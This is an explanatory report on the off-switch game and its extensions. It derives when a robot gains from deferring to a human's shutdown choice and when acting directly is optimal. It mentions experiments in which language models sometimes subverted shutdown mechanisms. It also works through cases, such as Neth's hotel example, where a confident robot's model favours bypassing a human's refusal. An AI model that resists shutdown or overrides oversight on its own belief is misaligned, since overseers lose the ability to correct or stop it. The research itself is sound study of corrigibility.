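# The off-switch theorem and the human's shutdown choice as evidence about the robot's payoff

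## The off-switch game and what its theorem says

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a machine that must choose between letting a person switch it off and going ahead without asking. It has two players, the human and the robot, and lasts at most two moves. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced the game and proved a short theorem about it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The theorem concerns a robot whose only objective is to benefit a particular person, but which is uncertain what would benefit her. If she stops the robot exactly when its plan would be bad for her, the robot can expect to do at least as well by letting her decide as by deciding alone. The conference version appeared under the same title in the 2017 proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

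The worry behind the model is old. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine built to reach some objective will usually fail to reach it once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Theorists tend to model an advanced AI system as an agent that maximises expected utility, which means it assigns a number to each outcome and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average. A goal that shutdown would frustrate is enough to make such an agent resist shutdown, even if it has no survival instinct.

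One response is to change the agent's utility function. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to do this so that the agent would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lists other attempts, such as designing an agent that cannot learn that shutdown is possible, or one that turns itself off as soon as it could do damage. In the off-switch game, the robot is instead uncertain about the utility function it is supposed to maximise, and treats the human as someone who knows more about it.

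Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recast the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which an informed player sends messages to an uninformed one, and prove again that a robot facing a rational human stays under her supervision. They also cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Those experiments are a reason to care about the problem, but they don't test the theorem. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the architecture of current systems obviously corresponds to a rule like "maximise expected utility".

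### The assistance game

The robot's unusual objective comes from a more general model that the same research group had published shortly before. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) started from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from how she behaves. A robot that watches a person every morning can learn that she wants coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. So they fixed the robot's objective as getting reward for the human and left it to find out what her reward depends on.

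Formally, the human and the robot act in a shared environment, and after each step both receive the same reward. That reward depends on the state of the world, both their actions, and a parameter θ that only the human observes. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches her act. Its payoff is her actual reward, not its current estimate of it. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), describes it as two players who share a goal but have different information about it, and gives the off-switch game as one example.

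An example in Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) shows how a human's behaviour carries information. A paperclip and a staple are together worth a dollar to Harriet, but her robot, Robbie, does not know how much each is worth. She first makes two items by hand, and Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. In the game's solution, Harriet makes two staples if a paperclip is worth less than 44.6 cents to her, two paperclips if it is worth more than 55.4 cents, and one of each in between, and Robbie makes the matching choice. He does not learn her exact valuation, but he learns enough to choose well for her. In the off-switch game, the human's message is even less detailed, a single yes or no.

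### Moves and payoffs

The robot has one action in view, and it moves first. It has three options.

- It can act directly, which means carrying out the action without giving the human the chance to stop it. Disabling the switch is one way to do this, but any route around her oversight counts.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and letting her choice settle whether it happens.
- It can switch itself off.

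The human has a choice only if the robot defers. She can then switch the robot off, which stops the proposed action, or leave it on, which lets the action proceed.

The payoff, U, is the value to the robot of carrying out its proposed action, relative to being off. Setting the value of being off to zero loses no generality, because only differences in value matter. A payoff of −5 means the action is five units worse than being off. Because this is an assistance game, U is also the action's value to the human.

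| Robot's move | Robot's payoff if the human would choose "off" | Robot's payoff if the human would choose "on" |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
| Act directly | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows U when she chooses, while the robot has only a belief, meaning a probability distribution over U's possible values. Wängberg and colleagues model this as an earlier move by Nature, which draws U at random and shows it only to the human. She cannot simply tell the robot U, because people cannot write down their utility functions correctly. The robot's uncertainty may also concern facts rather than her tastes. It might know what she likes but not that her trip is cancelled, and so choose something she knows to be a disaster.

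The last part of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model is the human's policy, π, which gives the probability that she lets the action run for each value of U. A rational human, in this model, stops the action exactly when its payoff is negative, so π(U) is 1 when U is zero or more and 0 when U is below zero. Other policies describe people who make mistakes. In the extreme case, the probability is the same for every U, as if she tossed a coin, and her choice gives the robot no information about whether the action is a good idea.

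The model is deliberately simple, and its inventors compare it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which represents many more complicated situations. The human could represent all of humanity, and the robot could represent every AI system. The game has only one round and no deception, and asking the human does not lower the payoff. Wängberg and colleagues stress that the game does not need a literal switch and covers any case in which an agent can hand a decision to a person.

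### The incentive to defer

Without the option of asking, the robot would act if the expected payoff were positive and switch itself off if it were negative. The value of its best unaided choice is therefore the larger of E[U] and zero, where E stands for the average under the robot's belief. If it defers, it receives U when she lets the action run and nothing when she does not, which on average comes to E[π(U)·U]. The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the difference:

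Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

The paper describes Δ as the difference between acting and the next best option, but its equation defines Δ as the advantage of deferring, and the results use the equation's definition. The robot does best by deferring when Δ is positive, and by acting or switching itself off without deferring when Δ is negative.

Russell works through the calculation using a hotel booking. Robbie, now Harriet's personal assistant, could book her into an expensive hotel but does not know how she would weigh the comfort against the price. His belief about the net value to her is uniform between −40 and 60, so he considers every value in that range equally likely, and the average is 10. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. If those were the only choices, Robbie would book, with a 40 per cent chance of making Harriet worse off.

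If Robbie asks first, Harriet agrees whenever the hotel is worth something positive to her, which has a 60 per cent chance. Given that she agrees, Robbie's belief about the payoff is uniform between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. She refuses with a 40 per cent chance, and the payoff is then zero. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, so Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The whole gain comes from her refusing the bookings she would have regretted, which have a probability of 0.4 and an average payoff of −20. If Harriet decided by tossing a coin, asking her would cut Robbie's expected payoff from 10 to 5.

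### The theorem

Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper generalises the hotel. It assumes a rational human and makes no assumption about the shape of the robot's belief. It has two parts:

1. Δ is never negative, so deferring is always at least as good as the better of acting directly and switching off.
2. If the robot gives some positive probability to U being above zero and some to its being below zero, Δ is strictly positive, and deferring is the only best move.

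If U is positive, the action is good for the human, so she lets it run and the robot gets U, as it would have by acting directly. If U is negative, she stops the action and the robot gets zero, as it would have by switching off. So deferring gives the robot the larger of U and zero. Acting directly gives it less when U is negative, and switching off gives it less when U is positive. A robot that considers both cases possible therefore expects to do worse by committing in advance to either option, which is the second part of the theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken the result to a standard theorem in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value.

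They also give the size of the incentive, Δ. With a rational human, Δ is the smaller of two amounts: the expected loss she spares the robot by blocking bad actions, and the expected gain she allows it by letting good ones through. For the hotel, these are 0.4 × 20 = 8 and 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ is 8, as already found.

The same arithmetic applies to other beliefs. Russell mentions the mirror image of his example, a range of −60 to 40, in which Robbie would drop the plan if he had to decide alone. Neth uses a range of −10 to 90, in which the robot is already 90 per cent sure that the human will be pleased. The remaining rows below cover other uniform beliefs.

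| Robot's belief about U (uniform) | Acting directly | Switching off | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 8 |
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 0 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Two patterns in the table also hold for the bell-shaped (Gaussian) beliefs that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot. The robot's incentive to ask shrinks as the average payoff moves away from zero in either direction, and, for a fixed average, it grows with the spread. The ranges −40 to 60 and −10 to 30 both average 10, but the wider one gives more than six times the incentive. A robot that is 90 per cent sure of Harriet's answer still does best to ask, so the theorem still holds, but the incentive is so small that losing half a unit of payoff by asking would cancel it. Russell thinks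 this is as it should be, since Harriet's time is valuable and a robot that is nearly certain of her answer ought not to keep interrupting her. In the last row the robot is certain that the action will do no harm, so it gains nothing by asking.

Designers should not make robots as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a population of customers, each of whom gives the robot a noisy estimate of what the action is worth to her. If a designer programs the robot to treat those estimates as noisier than they are, the robot has more incentive to defer but produces less value on average. Average value is highest when the robot's uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and exaggerating that uncertainty reduces the value more sharply when the robot has more actions to choose among.

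Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it a "key assumption" of the model that the human can be described as "acting, at least probabilistically, in accordance with a utility function". "At least probabilistically" leaves room for human error, though Theorem 1 itself assumes a human who makes none. Russell similarly assumes, for the whole programme of building provably beneficial machines, that people have roughly coherent and stable preferences about the future. He puts this among the assumptions without which "we might as well go home".

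The assumption combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others. There has to be a number that measures how good the action is for the human. She has to know that number, or at least behave as though she did, and choose "off" or "on" according to its sign. The assistance game adds that the robot's payoff is the same number. If all this is true, the theorem holds. But the argument from good cases and bad cases doesn't depend on where her utility function came from, whether it covers anything beyond the action in front of her, or how she arrived at her answer. Which part of the assumption, then, does the proof use?

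## The exact condition on the human's choice

The theorem assumes a rational human, but its proof uses only one consequence of her rationality. When she chooses "off", the robot can infer that the action's average payoff is zero or less, and when she chooses "on", that it is zero or more. A rational human's choices always have this property, and so do the choices of many people who make mistakes. It is also exactly what the robot needs: deferring is at least as good as both acting directly and switching off if and only if

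E[U | off] ≤ 0 ≤ E[U | on]

Here E[U | off] is the payoff the robot would expect from the action if it learned that she had chosen "off", and E[U | on] is the same for "on". This is the evidence condition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not state it in this form, but it follows from their first equation in one short step.

### Deriving the condition

Deferring pays U after "on" and zero after "off", so it is worth P(on)·E[U | on], where P(on) is the probability, in the robot's belief, that she chooses "on". If the robot acts directly, it receives U whatever she would have chosen, which is worth P(on)·E[U | on] + P(off)·E[U | off]. Switching off is worth zero. Subtraction gives two differences:

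- Deferring minus acting directly: −P(off)·E[U | off]
- Deferring minus switching off: P(on)·E[U | on]

Deferring has a different outcome from acting directly only when she would say "off". The robot then gets zero instead of U, which is better on average if the actions she refuses have a negative average payoff. Deferring has a different outcome from switching off only when she would say "on", and it is better on average if the actions she approves have a positive average payoff. Each difference is weighted by the probability of that answer, which is never negative, so deferring is at least as good as both alternatives exactly when the evidence condition holds. If she would never give one of the answers, the part of the condition about that answer doesn't apply. Deferring is strictly better than both alternatives only if each answer is possible and both inequalities are strict.

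In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' equation, the incentive to defer, Δ, is the smaller of E[−U(1 − π(U))] and E[U·π(U)], where π is the human's policy. Dividing these amounts by P(off) and P(on), respectively, gives −E[U | off] and E[U | on]. This division is the only step missing from their paper. To decide whether to ask, the robot therefore needs only the average payoff of the actions the human would refuse and the average payoff of those she would approve, not her whole policy.

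The condition also explains why the robot has to be uncertain. Suppose Robbie is sure that the hotel is worth 10 to Harriet. No answer from her can change his estimate, so E[U | off] is 10 and the condition fails, unless he is also sure that she will never refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that deferring is optimal for a robot that is certain of U only if the human is rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reach a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's utility from her past choices. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred.

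If asking lowers the payoff by c, both differences have to be at least c, so it isn't enough for the two averages to have the right signs. Benavoli and colleagues find that, for any positive c, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never does best by deferring, even if she is perfectly rational.

### Rationality is sufficient but not necessary

If the human is rational, she refuses only actions with a negative payoff and approves only actions with a payoff of zero or more, so the average payoffs of refused and approved actions have the right signs whatever the robot believes. This is the entire first part of Theorem 1. "Rational" here includes knowing U. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024), a human who reasons perfectly from what she can see refuses an action worth 3 and approves one worth −1, because the robot has information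 she lacks.

The averages can have the right signs even if many individual answers are wrong. In Russell's hotel example, where values range from −40 to 60, suppose Harriet is too frugal and refuses any hotel worth less than 20 to her. She wrongly turns down every hotel worth between 0 and 20, a fifth of the range. But the hotels she refuses are still worth −10 on average, and those she approves are worth 40 on average. Deferring is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16, against 10 for booking without asking, so Robbie should still ask.

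Robbie stops gaining from Harriet's answer only when she refuses every hotel worth less than 40. She is then wrong 40 per cent of the time, the refused hotels average exactly zero, and deferring is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10, the same as booking without asking. If she errs in the other direction and approves hotels worth as little as −30, she refuses only 10 per cent of the time, but her refusals are very informative because the refused hotels average −35. Deferring is then worth 13.5.

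Wängberg and colleagues published the closest existing result. They calculate the value of deferring from five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average payoff of good actions, the average payoff of bad actions, and the probability that the human judges correctly in each of the two cases. (The last term of the printed theorem has the probability that she is right about a bad action where it should have the probability that she is wrong. The proof has the correct version.)

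The paper overstates its result by presenting it as a complete account for any belief and any pattern of error. The five numbers are enough only if the human's mistakes are unrelated to how good the action is among good actions, and to how bad it is among bad ones. The frugal Harriet wrongly refuses a third of the good hotels, so the paper's formula gives deferring a value of 0.6 × 2/3 × 30 = 12. The correct value is 16, because the good hotels she refuses are the least valuable ones. The evidence condition avoids this problem by using the average payoff of the actions she refuses or approves.

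### Correlation is necessary but not sufficient

The covariance between her choice and the payoff U can express both halves of the condition in a single formula. With "on" counted as 1 and "off" as 0, Cov(on, U) = E[on·U] − P(on)·E[U]. It is positive when she tends to let better actions run and negative when she tends to let worse ones run. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

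The value of deferring is E[on·U], which equals Cov(on, U) + P(on)·E[U]. To find Δ, subtract the value of the robot's best unaided choice. If E[U] is positive, the robot would act, so subtract E[U], which leaves Cov(on, U) − P(off)·E[U]. If E[U] is negative, the robot would switch itself off, so subtract zero, which leaves Cov(on, U) − P(on)·|E[U]|. In both cases, the last term contains the probability that the human overrules the robot by choosing the opposite of what it would have done alone. So

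Δ = Cov(on, U) − |E[U]| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

This derivation holds whatever the shape of the robot's belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second theorem is the special case in which the belief is bell-shaped. In the original hotel example, with a rational Harriet, the covariance is 18 − 0.6 × 10 = 12. She overrules Robbie with probability 0.4, so the other term is 10 × 0.4 = 4, and Δ is 12 − 4 = 8.

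The loss term, |E[U]| times the probability that she overrules the robot, is what the robot would lose if she overruled it equally often but at random. The covariance is what it gains because her interference is not random. Δ is positive only if the covariance exceeds the loss, so a positive correlation between her choice and the payoff is necessary but not sufficient.

The covariance can also be written as P(on) × P(off) × (E[U | on] − E[U | off]), so a positive correlation means only that the robot expects more from the action after "on" than after "off". The evidence condition also requires the two estimates to lie on opposite sides of zero. How strong the correlation must be depends on the robot's initial estimate. If its belief is uniform between −50 and 50, that estimate is zero, and any positive correlation is enough. A human who gives the wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, regardless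 of the stakes, has a correlation with the payoff of only about 0.09, but deferring to her still has an expected payoff of 1.25, compared with zero for either acting or switching off.

The formula treats a robot inclined to act the same way as one inclined to switch itself off, so a belief between −40 and 60 and its mirror image between −60 and 40 both give a Δ of 8. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that reversing the sign of every payoff in the robot's belief leaves Δ unchanged if the human is as likely to approve an action worth x as to refuse one worth −x. Reversing the payoffs then also swaps her answers, so the covariance, the size of the average payoff and the probability that she overrules the robot all stay the same.

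### A switch that lightning presses

Suppose that lightning, instead of a person, determines whether the robot shuts down. The strike is independent of U, so E[U | off] and E[U | on] both equal E[U], and the evidence condition holds only if E[U] is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar argument about a human whom the robot treats as part of the environment. Leaving the decision to chance gives the robot a weighted average of E[U] and zero, which can't be better than the larger of the two. It is harmless only when the two values are equal or the outcome is certain to be the one the robot would have chosen.

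In the hotel example, a 1 per cent chance that lightning stops the booking lowers Robbie's expected payoff of 10 by 0.1. Harriet, if she is rational, has a 40 per cent chance of stopping it, but her ability to do so raises his expected payoff by 8. The same objective therefore gives Robbie a reason to protect himself from lightning and to leave Harriet's switch alone.

Harriet's choice can also carry a lot of information about U and still be no more useful to Robbie than lightning. If she refused only the hotels that were either very good or very bad for her, Robbie would learn a lot from a refusal. But if the refused hotels still had an average value of 10, deferring to her would reduce his expected payoff as much as lightning that struck equally often. Robbie benefits from information about whether the average payoff is above or below zero.

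### How much error the robot can tolerate

Neth gives an example in which the human is nearly always right but the robot still does best not to ask. Robbie again believes that the hotel's value to Harriet lies between −10 and 90, with a 90 per cent chance that it pleases her and an expected value of 40 for booking without asking. The answer he receives is wrong with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. A noisy channel could cause the error by turning "yes" into "no". Neth also mentions that people lie about their preferences, deceive themselves, or give misleading answers for strategic reasons, which are harder problems to fix than a noisy channel.

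Good hotels are worth 45 on average in this belief, and bad ones −5. Robbie books a good hotel if the answer is right and a bad one if the answer is wrong, so deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

The value of deferring falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent, the limit Neth reports. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Neth puts it at slightly less than 40, and the formula gives 39.68. The other figures in the table are new calculations from the same set-up.

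| Probability of a wrong answer (ε) | Value of deferring | Δ | Robbie's estimate after "off" | Correlation between answer and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.50 | 0.50 | −5.0 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 40.09 | 0.09 | −0.8 | 0.49 |
| 2% | 39.68 | −0.32 | 2.8 | 0.47 |
| 5% | 38.45 | −1.55 | 11.1 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 20.00 | −20.00 | 40.0 | 0.00 |

With an error rate of 2 per cent, the correlation is about 0.47, only a little lower than with a rational human. A refusal lowers Robbie's estimate from 40 to about 2.8, which is still above zero, so he would rather book the hotel that she has just refused. In the covariance formula, the covariance of 4.32 is smaller than the loss from being overruled, which is 40 × 0.116 = 4.64.

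After hearing "off", Robbie thinks she is probably right to refuse, giving a probability of about 84 per cent to the hotel being bad for her. But a bad hotel loses her only 5 on average and a good one gains her 45, so the hotel's expected payoff is still positive. As Neth points out, hearing her answer would do no harm if Robbie could then choose freely, but deferring commits him to following it.

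The same reasoning gives a general limit on the error rate. Let p be the probability that the action is bad, l the average loss if it is bad, and g the average gain if it is good. Suppose that the robot would act if it had to decide alone, and that the human is wrong with probability ε whatever the payoff. Compared with acting directly, deferring saves the robot (1 − ε)pl by blocking bad actions and costs it ε(1 − p)g by blocking good ones. The saving is at least as large as the cost when

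ε ≤ pl / (pl + (1 − p)g)

For Neth's example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 40.5), or about 1.2 per cent. Neth does not give the general formula, but it also follows from Wängberg and colleagues' five-number result if the human is equally likely to err on good and bad actions. If the robot would switch itself off when deciding alone, (1 − p)g replaces pl in the numerator.

The numerator is therefore the incentive to defer to a rational human, and the denominator is the average size of the payoff, ignoring its sign. The tolerance can't exceed 50 per cent, which it reaches when expected gains and losses are equal, as they are for a belief between −50 and 50. For Russell's hotel it is 8/26, or about 31 per cent. For a belief between −10 and 30 it is 10 per cent, and for one between −1 and 99 it is about 0.01 per cent. Neth points out that for any probability of a misleading answer above zero, a robot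 can be confident enough in its belief that it does best by not asking.

The limit applies to errors that are equally likely whatever the stakes, so a robot needs to know more than the human's error rate to decide whether to defer. In Neth's example, a Harriet who refused every hotel worth less than 8 to her would be wrong 8 per cent of the time. Robbie should still defer to her, because the hotels she refuses are worth −1 on average. But he should not defer to a Harriet who errs at random only 2 per cent of the time, because some of those errors would make her refuse a hotel worth 80 or 90.

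One reply to Neth's example is that Robbie is right not to ask. If the human's answers are so unreliable that deferring is worse in expectation, a robot that wants to benefit her should not have to follow them. Neth accepts that this is reasonable if the robot's initial belief is reasonable. But the averages in the evidence condition are calculated from the robot's belief, which can be wrong. A robot that wrongly thought a harmful action had only a 10 per cent chance of being bad could ignore a human who was almost always right.

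The game was meant to spare designers from writing down the correct utility function, but according to Neth, writing down the correct initial belief about people's preferences is presumably just as hard. This doesn't matter if the human is rational and the robot knows it, because the condition then holds for every belief about U. If the robot thinks she might make a mistake, whether it defers depends on the belief its designers gave it.

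### The payoff need not be the human's own utility

The derivation uses the robot's joint distribution over the human's answer and the payoff, which is the probability the robot assigns to each combination of the two. The human's motives and knowledge matter only through their effect on this distribution, so two very different people who produce the same distribution give the robot the same incentive to defer.

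Wängberg and colleagues use a similar equivalence to model an erring human as a rational one with a different utility function. Someone who makes the right choice with probability q behaves exactly like someone who rationally pursues U with probability q and the opposite of U otherwise. The value of deferring is therefore the same whether the robot models the human as making mistakes or as sometimes wanting something else.

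The proof therefore holds even if U isn't the human's utility. Suppose that Robbie's payoff is the profit that Harriet's employer will make from her trip, and that his belief about it is uniform between −40 and 60. Harriet doesn't know or care what the profit will be. She refuses hotels far from the office because she dislikes commuting, and these are exactly the hotels that would lose her employer money. Deferring to her is worth 18 and Δ is 8, just as in the original example. But if the distant hotels are the profitable ones, the hotels she refuses average 30 and the ones she approves average −20. Deferring to her is then worth −8, although she is just as rational about her own comfort.

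In the assistance game, U is the human's own utility, so the robot has reason to expect her to refuse bad actions and approve good ones. The proof uses only this relation between her answers and the payoff, which means U can be any quantity to which the robot can assign an expected value.

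## How human error and missing information weaken the evidence

Even when U is the human's own utility, her choice to shut the robot down or not can be weak evidence about U. She may misjudge the action, or she may reason correctly but still choose badly because she lacks information the robot has.

### Errors that depend on the stakes

People get close calls wrong more often than they mistake a disaster for a success. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a person with this pattern of error noisily rational and give her the policy

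π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is, in the same units as U. If β is 10, she approves an action worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time and one worth 40 about 98 per cent of the time. She also wrongly approves an action worth −10 about 27 per cent of the time. She becomes rational as β falls towards zero, and as β grows, her chance of approving any given action approaches 50 per cent.

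The table applies this policy to Russell's hotel example, where the robot's belief about the payoff is uniform between −40 and 60. The last column gives the incentive to defer if Harriet made mistakes at the same overall rate but regardless of the stakes. All the figures were calculated for this report.

| β | Wrong answers | Value of deferring | Δ | Δ if errors ignored the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
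| 0 | 0% | 18.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 14% | 16.5 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 24% | 13.7 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 38% | 9.4 | −0.6 | −1.8 |

Robbie should stop asking Harriet once β exceeds about 43, when she is wrong roughly 36 per cent of the time. The limit was 31 per cent for errors unrelated to the stakes. It is higher here because most of her mistakes concern hotels worth close to nothing, so they do little harm. The limit rises proportionally much more in Neth's example, from 1.2 per cent for errors unrelated to the stakes to nearly 8 per cent for a noisily rational human.

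How much error the robot can tolerate depends heavily on the assumption that the human rarely makes big mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present this assumption as a very simple kind of suboptimality, chosen because real human decision-making is hard to model. But someone who is frightened or misinformed may well be least reliable when the stakes are highest.

### The theorem for a bell-shaped belief

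For a robot whose belief about U is normal (bell-shaped), with mean µ and variance σ², Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper gives the incentive to defer as

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |µ|Pr(C)

C (for "correction") is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, so the second term is the loss term from the covariance formula.

In the first term, π′ is the slope of her policy, or how fast her probability of approval rises with the payoff. E[π′] is the average of this slope over the payoffs the robot considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this average as a loose measure of her rationality. The formula multiplies it by the robot's uncertainty.

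This first term is the covariance between her choice and the payoff, in a form that holds only for normal beliefs. A normal density p has the special property that p′(u) = −(u − µ)p(u)/σ². Integration by parts then gives

Cov(on, U) = ∫(u − µ)π(u)p(u)du = −σ²∫π(u)p′(u)du = σ²∫π(u)′p(u)du = σ²E[π′]

The boundary terms vanish because p falls to zero at both extremes while π stays between 0 and 1. With other beliefs, σ²E[π′] and the covariance can differ. In the hotel example with a rational Harriet, whose policy jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, σ²E[π′] is about 8.3 and the covariance is 12.

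If the human is noisily rational, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. The numerator is the average variance of her yes-or-no answer, given the payoff. For a given β, this variance is small if she is almost certain to give the same answer whatever the payoff turns out to be. The robot then gains little by asking. The robot's incentive to ask also shrinks when β is large, because her answers hardly respond to the payoff.

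A similar model makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that the human sees the payoff with a normally distributed error and approves whatever looks positive to her. Their formula for the value of deferring implies that, when µ is positive,

Δ = (σ²/τ)φ(µ/τ) − µΦ(−µ/τ), where τ² = σ² + s²

Here s is the standard deviation of her error, φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. Suppose the robot expects a payoff of 10 with a standard deviation of 30. If she makes no errors, Δ is 11.3 − 3.7 = 7.6. If s is 40, the covariance falls to 7.0 and corrections become more frequent, so Δ is 7.0 − 4.2 = 2.8. If s is 80, Δ is about −0.4. But if the robot's own standard deviation is only 10, Δ is already −3.1 when s is 40, so asking the same person lowers the expected payoff of this more confident robot.

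### Other beliefs and other errors

Wängberg and colleagues object that bell-shaped beliefs and logistic errors are often unnatural assumptions. Their model lets the robot have any belief and the human's chance of error depend on the payoff. They treat an erring human as a rational one who sometimes pursues the opposite of U, so that they can use ordinary game theory, which assumes rational players.

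The paper builds this into the game with the Harsanyi transformation, which replaces a player's unknown characteristics with a random move by Nature. Nature first draws the payoff U, then draws whether the human has the robot's utility function or its exact negative. Grouping the possibilities by the sign of U leaves four small games. In two of them the players want the same thing, and in the other two one player's gain is the other's loss. Averaging over the four games gives the paper's five-number formula for the value of deferring.

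This approach separates two kinds of mistake that a single error rate would combine. Suppose Harriet is right about 90 per cent of good hotels but only 60 per cent of bad ones. Compared with booking without asking, deferring to her costs Robbie 0.6 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.8 in good hotels refused and saves him 0.4 × 0.6 × 20 = 4.8 in bad hotels avoided, so Δ is 3. If the two percentages are the other way round, the cost and the saving are both 7.2, and he gains nothing by asking. (The corollary in which the paper makes this comparison contains a misprint. It has the probability that she is right about a good action where it should have the probability that she is wrong, and the printed condition could never hold.)

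Benavoli and colleagues object that this model turns a fallible person into someone who tries to minimise utility, which they call counterintuitive. With only two options, the objection does not affect the result, because choosing wrongly is the same as choosing the worst option. The objection matters more when the robot also learns from the person's other choices. Someone who misjudges close calls still reveals a lot about her preferences when the options differ greatly in value, whereas a utility-minimiser's choices would consistently indicate the reverse of her preferences. Benavoli and colleagues also object that Wängberg and colleagues' robot never learns the human's preferences.

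### A robot that is sure of itself

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They argue that the car should not offer such a young passenger an obvious way to turn it off. There is little uncertainty about what the car should do, so σ is small, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so β is large. If something were wrong with the car, the toddler would struggle to understand the problem or respond to it. The argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, and they say it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

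*The Veto Variable* (2026) draws a similar lesson from later work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell. If a human is not perfectly rational, a robot with a good model of her preferences can serve her better by acting on them than by following her instructions literally. But in the off-switch game, β, the parameter for how rational the human is, is part of the robot's model. A robot that underestimated a competent adult's rationality would therefore discount her choice to switch it off, as it would a toddler's.

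Complete certainty is the limiting case. Suppose that the robot is sure that U equals some number u. The general formula from the previous section then makes Δ the smaller of −u(1 − π(u)) and uπ(u). If u is positive, the smaller amount is −u(1 − π(u)), the expected loss from a wrong refusal. If u is negative, it is uπ(u), the expected loss from a wrong approval. Neither can be greater than zero, and each equals zero only if the human never makes that mistake. This proves Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper, which the previous section mentioned. Even with a rational human, a robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring. (The printed proof has the two cases the wrong way round, as does the proof of Theorem 2, but both results are correct.)

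The way a robot learns can make it certain in this sense without good evidence. In the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, the human first sends the robot her choices between pairs of options, which it uses to estimate her utility function. The robot then considers replacing the status quo with a new option, and can make the change, do nothing, or defer to her. She makes random errors both in the choices she first sends and when the robot defers to her.

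In each of the 1,000 simulations, Benavoli and colleagues drew a utility function at random and generated the noisy choices from it. They compared four ways for the robot to learn from these choices. The robot that never deferred kept only the most probable utility function, which they treat as equivalent to estimating utility with a neural network. The other three methods kept a probability distribution over utility functions, calculated with varying accuracy. They led to similar decisions, and the most accurate method came closest to the optimal ones.

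The robot with a single estimate could never defer, because it behaves as if it knew U. The simulation is more informative about the other three methods, because it suggests that even a rough estimate of uncertainty may be enough. But the model gives the robot and the human the same correct prior distribution over utility functions, which is admittedly unlikely in real applications. Benavoli and colleagues show in a later paper that when a person is forced to choose between options she cannot compare, her choices look noisy to the robot, which can mistake her inability to compare them for error.

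### A rational human who sees less

The human in these models either knows U or sees it with some error. In *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (2024), the first version of *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues instead keep her perfectly rational but limit what she can observe. The state of the world is random, and the human and the robot each receive a private observation that depends on it. They then play the off-switch game as before, and both receive the same payoff. Both know the rules and the probabilities, and asking does not reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies that maximizes the players' expected payoff.

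In one of their examples, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the robot knows whether the deletion code is written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth zero, and running it has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
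| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always defers, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is then 1. The robot can raise this to 7/4, the highest possible, by running legacy code without asking and deferring only when the code is modern.

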